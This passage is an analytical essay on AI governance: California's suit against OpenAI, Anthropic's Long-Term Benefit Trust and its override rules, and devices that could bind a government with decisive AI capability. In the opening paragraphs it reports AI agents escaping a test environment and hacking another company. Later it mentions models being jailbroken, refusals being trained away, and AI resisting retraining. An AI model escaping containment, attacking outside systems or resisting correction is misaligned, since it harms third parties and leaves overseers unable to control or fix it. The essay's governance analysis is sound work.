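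Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it. Its first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case if the nonprofit had given up control. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

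The safety committee's power to halt releases wouldn't have stopped that attack because the models involved were experimental, but the committee also oversees model development. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If he is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI has been able to limit what he knows, even though it can't dismiss him.

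## Who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so no attorney general has a special duty to watch over its mission. Its main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that Anthropic designed and that has the right to choose most of the company's directors.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough. The law lets directors balance the public purpose against profit, but doesn't make them answer to the public if they favour profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance, and courts generally defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

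*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a Delaware purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, in this case Anthropic's mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

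Humanity can't sue the trustees, so the trust agreement had to specify who could. The 2023 version gave that right to Anthropic and to any group of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough, though the trust exists partly to restrain these same parties. They could sue trustees who neglected the mission, but they would have more to gain from suing trustees whose caution cost them money.

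The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says that they own no shares in the company, take no part of its profits and receive pay only for their work as trustees. They would therefore lose no money if a delay cost Anthropic billions.

The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which pay no dividends but let it elect and remove some of the directors. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, reports that these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and selling most of the company's shares.

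*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't cancel a product launch themselves and can only choose directors who might. Press accounts sometimes make the trust sound more powerful than this. For example, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

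### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats and gave the trust four of them.

The trust did not use this right in full until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust's appointees therefore seem to have outnumbered the other directors for less than seven weeks.

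The vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others. As loops points out, the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have won a vote against all three of the trust's choices. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

### Changing the trust without its consent

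Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment, so it included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience of the arrangement and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic described these provisions in 2023 but did not give the percentages.

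Some of the figures were in the certificate of incorporation, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* analyses. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the threshold change to November 2025, a year after the trust's powers took full effect. The table compares those terms with the ones Anthropic adopted for its share offering in November 2026.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 | After the 2026 offering |
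|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the trust may fill | One of five, rising to three | Three of five, later four of seven | Four of seven |
| Who fills the others | Common shareholders and investors with preferred shares | The same | Mainly the founders |
| Who can change the trust's powers | Holders of 75% of all votes, or certain groups of shareholders voting separately | Holders of 85% of all votes, or separate groups that include 75% of the founders' voting stock | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

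Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% of the votes helped the trust, because holders of a little over 15% could now block that route. The certificate also required 75% of the directors to approve a change to the trust's powers. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so at least two of the three chosen by the trust would have had to agree.

This protection covered only the certificate, however. Other rules, including any for overriding the trustees, were in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. loops found nothing in the certificate that let shareholders overrule the trust. The certificate did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Shareholders who could rewrite the trust agreement might therefore have another two-step escape, first installing trustees who would agree to the conversion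 and then getting their consent.

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights for the offering and described them in a Form S-1, which companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a new kind of share, Class E. It carries no economic rights, and its holders can vote "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

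*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure is very difficult and needs substantial agreement from several parties. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, because thousands of employees may be hard to persuade. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders may be able to remove the trust's powers without outside investors, who can't do it without the founders. How secure the trust is against the founders then depends on how many employees' votes they need.

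### The founders' share

The new structure also gives the founders Class F, a single share held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and that its purpose was to help protect them from outside shareholders.

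Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock can't dilute the share, and that a founder can give away 98% of their own holding and still have a say in the share's vote. This matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80%. Four founders who agree can settle a general vote, or two if only three remain. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary Class A shares.

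The founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share expires, the trust will still elect most of the board, and nobody will take over the founders' 50.1%.

Trading began on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced a day later that the offering had closed. The public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before costs, so it won't need more money from investors soon, and they have less opportunity to demand changes in return for funding.

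### If the trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose that Anthropic has finished a new model. The directors chosen by the trust want three more months of safety work, but the founders want to release it now. The dispute might go like this:

1. The founders begin with the advantage, because Dario Amodei runs the company and the trustees can't give him orders. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions.
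2. The trust's directors propose a delay at a board meeting. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company, so it can order a delay without a special rule. If the trust has filled its four seats and all four vote together, they win by four to three. If a seat is vacant and the old tie-break still applies, the vote is three to three and Amodei can decide to release the model.
3. If one of the four sides with the founders, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again.
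4. If Amodei ignores the board's order, the board can dismiss him. The founders can't prevent this with their 50.1%, because their share doesn't let them elect or remove the trust's directors.
5. The founders ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. If they win, they can change who controls the board and release the model. Until then, the order to delay stands.

The trust's directors can therefore prevail at first if they stay united and the trust keeps its seats filled. The last step resembles the OpenAI crisis of 2023, except that Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to win by a formal vote, without threatening to resign.

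The employees could also refuse. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, so directors who explained the danger would have a better chance of persuading them than OpenAI's directors had with OpenAI's employees. But employees often own shares in their company, so a long delay could cost them money. They also work for the people asking for their votes.

The founders might never need to take the last step. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders' ability to overrule the trustees could restrain them even if nobody ever used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trustees think delaying a model's release would do 10 units of good, while permanently losing their powers would do 100 units of harm. If they see more than about a 9% chance that the founders will respond by overruling them, they do better to allow the release. They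 might reason this way about every release and so never use the powers they were trying to keep.

### Founders, investors and successors

Elster asked whether the makers of constitutions bind themselves or only others, and for the trust the answer is mixed. The founders did bind themselves, more clearly than the makers in most of the constitutional cases Elster considered. When they set up the trust, they expected to be running Anthropic when the hardest decisions came, but they still gave up the prospect of choosing most of the directors, and those directors can dismiss them.

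The 2026 changes loosened the constraints on Anthropic's founders. Previously, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred investors elected one. The founders' share can now decide all three elections, and the founders may also have a way to overrule the trust.

Investors gave up more. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. They bought the shares knowing this, so they have little basis for complaining that the founders broke a promise to them. Some partners without votes still have influence because they make chips or rent out computing power that Anthropic needs.

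The structure will most restrain the founders' successors, who had no part in designing it. A future chief executive won't have the founders' share and will face a board that the trust mostly selects. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at once.

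A reasonable defence of this is that the founders know their own intentions better than those of someone who takes over in 2045, and that the risk of a type shift grows as people leave. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But their own aims could also change, and most power holders think they are unusually trustworthy.

### Is an override a weakness?

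Anthropic's best argument for an override is that the trustees might be wrong. They choose their own successors, no voter can remove them, and a few bad appointments could give control of a very powerful company to people who don't understand it or who want to use it for other ends. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the Class T share went to someone who didn't support the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but only shareholders could sue to enforce them.

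But the founders and employees are poorly placed to judge whether the trustees have abused their powers, since the trust is most useful when it opposes what they want. Governments that declare their own emergencies have the same problem.

Critics also doubt that the trustees would oppose the founders. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 its members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, the first kind of expertise Anthropic lists when it describes the trustees.

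Membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust, but he was not among the four trustees in October. Bernanke joined in June. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic published the S-1. New trustees bring fresh opinions, but they also depend more on the company to learn what is happening inside it.

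So far the trust has mostly made appointments. Two of its directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, where they can raise objections. The trust has also gained a role in outside reviews under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But its right to elect most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

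No publicly known dispute has yet forced the trust to choose between the founders' wishes and the mission. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because the founders and trustees have agreed about everything important or because the trustees have avoided fights they expected to lose.

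## What could bind a government or company that outgrows its enforcers?

Anthropic's founders and trustees have to obey Delaware's courts. No court could compel a government with decisive capability, or a company stronger than its own government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI made it strong enough to do so. They call such a threat "trampling".

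The United States would have a selfish reason to want rivals to believe it won't trample them. A rival that expects to be trampled might attack first, while it still has a chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war now would leave each side 20 points worse off and that being trampled later would leave the rival 200 points worse off. The rival then does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%.

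### Two reasons to doubt the promise

Patell and Guest think decisive capability would make a power shift especially hard to deal with, because a sum of money that is large now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Reputation doesn't help much either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about how AI systems might bind themselves, points out that if the stakes keep rising, most parties do best to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later.

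A type shift, meaning a change in what the power holder wants, could also undermine the promise. The rival may fully trust today's president but see a 12% chance that a successor will want to trample it. With the numbers above, that chance is enough to make the rival attack. Patell and Guest add that power may itself change what leaders want, and no official has ever held this much power.

Real rivals would be less certain than this, which helps. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone decisive capability, a 40% chance that the US would get it first, and a 60% chance that the US would then use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give a 12% chance of being trampled. If diplomacy and reassuring appointments lower the 60% to 40%, the total falls to 8% and the rival holds back. Modest measures could therefore prevent a war without binding anyone. The remaining problem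 is what could bind a government that gets decisive capability and has started to want to use it.

### Costs that any government would pay

Patell and Guest borrow a list of four costly signals from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
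| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Assets that a third party holds and may return |

Sunk costs can't prove good intentions here. Suppose a restrained US would gain nothing from trampling its rival, while an aggressive US would gain 100. The rival can't tell which it faces and will attack unless the US makes an expensive gesture of goodwill.

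| | Restrained US | Aggressive US |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture, and the rival attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Gesture costing 15, and no attack | −15 | 85 |
| Gesture costing 30, and no attack | −30 | 70 |
| Gesture costing 130, and no attack | −130 | −30 |

A restrained US would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive US would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to exploit its rival later. An aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whatever it does.

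The US could instead put up a forfeit that it loses only if it tramples the rival. A forfeit of 100 or more would stop even an aggressive US, and a restrained US would never lose it. Both kinds of government would accept the forfeit to avoid a war, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know because the forfeit would restrain either one. Patell and Guest say in their appendix that a government's change from one kind to the other can undermine this arrangement too. That seems right only if the forfeit has become too small, because a president who turned aggressive would face the same loss as any other.

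The power shift is the harder problem. If the gain from trampling grows from 100 to 1,000, the forfeit has to grow to at least 1,000. If the US also has an even chance of escaping payment, the forfeit has to reach 2,000. The earlier inequality for keeping a promise still applies, but AI may enormously increase the gain from breaking it.

A president's reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profits, and foreign governments may be unable to. Congress could raise the political cost by insisting that presidents consult it before using force, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or were expected by the president to do so. Patell and Guest note that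 an AI-enabled first strike might need no soldiers and take much less time.

### Assets in somebody else's hands

Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval. In escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with using escrow to restrain a very powerful state.

The US could wait until the third party returns its assets, say in 2040, and then trample its rival in 2041. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is AI chips. The US could keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the US broke its promise, so nobody would need to set a date for returning them.

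The amount is also hard to set. A deposit that would deter a much richer America in ten years may be more than Congress would accept now. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI doesn't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. Treasures can't be the only restraint, though, because a government ready to destroy another state probably won't stop to save them.

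A state with decisive capability might also take its chips back by force. It would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival. That makes seizure harder, but perhaps not hard enough to prevent it. The US could also bribe or threaten the host in advance, much as the seller in Schelling's example could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. A host strong enough to resist threats might keep the chips even if the US had kept the agreement, which is a risk for the US too.

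Patell and Guest consider replacing the host with a machine that would shut down important American data centres if it detected a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But that rule applied to a country much weaker than those enforcing it. An automatic penalty can also go off by mistake, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* recalls that unusual weather has nearly caused nuclear launches. The same essay argues that simple devices are easy for outsiders to understand but can't express complicated terms. A clever owner can also arrange everything around such devices so that they never go off.

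### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the US to trample anyone. It is the nearest equivalent to Ulysses's ropes. Under such a guarantee, American AI systems might lack the abilities that trampling requires, such as designing a decisive new weapon, or they might have those abilities but refuse to use them, even if the president gave the order.

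Developers can't yet build the second kind of system reliably. Users often get AI models to do things developers tried to prevent, and a government would have far more time and expertise than an ordinary user. Removing the abilities is no easier, because they may emerge as a by-product of making a system more capable in general.

Rivals would also have to verify the guarantee by confirming that every powerful system they know of is safe and that no secret ones exist. The first check would have to continue indefinitely, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The second might require tracking most of the computing power in the United States, which the US would be reluctant to allow.

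Even a system that never helped with weapons might invent a material or manufacturing method that human engineers then used to build them. A guarantee that ruled out all such inventions would also block much useful research.

The last obstacle is succession, because an AI that refuses to attack a rival might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Developers could try to train each system to help only with successors that have the same limit, but the risk of failure would grow with each generation. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limit on intact, the limit would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

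AI developers could already include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the published documents that describe how they want their systems to behave. Like law-following AI, this would be a weak constraint, because whoever controls the training could remove it. A system that resisted retraining would solve that problem but create a worse one, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

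Narrow limits are easier to build than a general ban on aggression. A missile needs only its location to disable itself over a rival's territory, but limiting it to self-defence would require a way to determine who started the war, and both sides would have reasons to falsify the evidence. Either limit would reassure the rival only if most American weapons had it and the US couldn't secretly build others without it.

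### Chips that lock in a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitored everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. The second processor could confirm to outsiders, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else about the run.

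The owner could also use the processor to make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. A company might program its chips to block training runs above a certain size for twelve months. It couldn't cancel the rule during that time, and its rivals could check that it was in place. If everyone agreed to renew their commitments six months before expiry, a company that failed to renew would give the others six months' warning.

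This would be self-binding in Elster's strict sense, because the owner would lose an option. But a chip can only enforce rules it can check, and it can measure the size of a calculation but not its purpose. A search for software flaws looks much the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A chip could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule against trampling others.

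A state could escape its commitment by making chips without the locks. That would take long enough to give other states time to respond, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that no single country has the full supply chain for the most advanced chips. A state that found a secret way to disable the locks could escape much faster.

That report also considers a stronger arrangement, in which major powers would set rules for nearly all AI chips and could change those rules only if every one of them signed the change. No member could then withdraw suddenly. But if one state learned how to get around the rules, it could refuse to sign a fix and stay free while its rivals were still bound. The report therefore concludes that an agreement that only lets states check on one another would probably be more stable, because the others could respond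 at once if one cheated.

### Sharing an enormous profit

A company might promise money instead of restraint. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate, for the broad benefit of humanity, a significant part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. A longer report on the proposal from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, says the commitment would be binding.

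A promise to share a windfall is easy to make while the windfall is still unlikely. Suppose a firm agrees to donate half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, and has a 1% chance of ever making $2 trillion in a year. If that could happen only once, the promise costs the firm $5 billion on average. If the firm does make that profit, it will owe $500 billion and may be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

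Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that firms need a reason to join and have to believe the others will pay. Investors may also prefer a competitor that hasn't signed. The essay *the windfall clause has a remedies problem* argues that there is no satisfactory legal remedy if a developer breaks the clause, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies differences between English and Delaware law that could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

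OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was a similar promise, and it ended after six years because the people who could change it agreed to. A windfall clause would need at least one party with the right to sue and no wish to settle for a small sum, such as a fund whose managers the firm neither pays nor appoints. Even then, the clause would work only if the firm still had to obey the courts.

### Dealing before anyone knows who will win

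The parties might do better to agree while each still fears losing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such deals to insurance, which must be bought before the loss occurs. In its main example, the United States or China will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

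At even odds, each side values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each of them 5,000. The table shows how the range of splits both sides would accept shrinks as the odds become more lopsided.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
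| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. Waiting reduces the amount left over to share on average, even though the odds might become closer. If the leader's chance is 90% now and is equally likely to move to 85% or 95%, that amount falls from 6,016 to an average of about 5,590.

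These results depend heavily on what leaders want. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 to each side at even odds, so an equal split would be no better. Leaders who value dominance for its own sake would like the split even less.

Forethought's broader reason for favouring these deals is that a single power that wins everything can impose its own values on everybody, and those values may be wrong. If there were two or more powers, people could compare them and have somewhere else to go. This argument seems strong, although it applies less well to a deal between two autocrats.

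The case against these deals is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood them. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government handed out vouchers for shares in national wealth. Many people had little idea what the vouchers were worth and sold them for trivial sums, which left a few insiders extremely rich. A government that signed away half of all future resources might make the same kind of mistake on behalf of its citizens' descendants. To limit the damage, Forethought suggests capping stakes at, say, 10% of what someone may later own, and cancelling deals that turn out to have been unwise from the start. It favours allowing the most promising deals gradually, and is keenest on those between great powers, which are also the hardest to enforce.

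If one side pulls ahead after signing an agreement, it might break the agreement to go from 5,000 units to 10,000. Under Forethought's assumptions, that gain is fairly small, so the stronger side would keep the agreement if breaking it had more than about a 7.5% chance of leaving that side with 1 unit. But a side with decisive capability may face almost no such risk.

The two powers could try to prevent this by growing at the same pace and responding to small breaches before they grew. That could work if each could see what the other was building, but a decisive technology may be easy to hide. They could also build a joint military force, run by AI systems, to enforce the agreement, but whoever captured that force could rule both countries. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

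A leading state would rather promise to respect a weaker rival's sovereignty than share its technology, but the rival has good reason not to accept the promise alone. The report on security applications of hardware guarantees warns that such a promise can cover only the technologies people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the weaker state might have too little economic and military leverage to ask for anything better.

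### A rule that nobody can repeal

These proposals mostly fail because somebody strong enough can undo them. But one that succeeded completely could do more harm than the failures. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI as capable as humans would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years.

A government or company that outgrows its enforcers could store its values in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. In a hard case, it could restart an AI system in its original state and ask for a ruling, or have many versions of the system vote. It could also forbid kinds of reasoning that might change its mind. If it had uncontested military and economic power as well, it could stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it.

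Suber argued that a permanent legal clause lasts only as long as later people and officials accept it. AI enforcers would remove that safeguard, because they would keep enforcing the clause even if a future majority and every human judge rejected it. Jefferson's complaint about the dead governing the living would then have no practical remedy.

*AGI and Lock-in* covers what would be feasible, not what is likely, and it assumes that developers can make AI systems follow the values they intend. Developers can't do this reliably yet, so nobody can build either a dependable guarantee of restraint or a permanent tyranny of this kind. Research that made such a guarantee possible would also help someone build such a tyranny.

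Time limits are the obvious compromise. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Patell and Guest note that restraint may only have to last until rivals catch up. But if one side has become much stronger by the time a deal expires, it can dictate the new terms. Both sides also have a reason to race for the best position before that date. Flexibility favours short commitments in ordinary politics, but here it has to be weighed against these dangers.

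### What is still missing

The table ranks the main devices by how much they need that doesn't yet exist, starting with the least.

| Device | Who could undo it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The firm and the other party together, or a firm that can ignore courts | A reliable legal remedy, and a reason for firms to sign |
| Chips or other assets in escrow | The host, or a state that can seize them | A host that the owner can't bribe or coerce, and a large enough deposit |
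| Chips with time-limited rules | A state that can break the locks or make other chips | Secure enclosures, and trusted checks on chip factories |
| Early power-sharing deal | Whichever side pulls ahead | Monitoring that would reveal secret projects, and an enforcer that neither side can capture |
| AI systems that always refuse to help with trampling | Whoever can retrain or replace them | Dependable training, proof that no secret systems exist, and limits that survive every new generation |

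The devices near the top need less new technology mainly because they rely more on existing courts and states, which a promiser with decisive capability would have outgrown. Time-limited chips look like the best compromise, because they wouldn't need a court to enforce them from day to day and a badly chosen rule would expire. But they would work only against an owner who couldn't quickly get other chips.

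These chips may also arrive too late. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the necessary security and checking methods could take several years to develop. Governments that want the chips would therefore have to fund the work before they know whether they will need them, and install them in data centres before any one state no longer needs the others.
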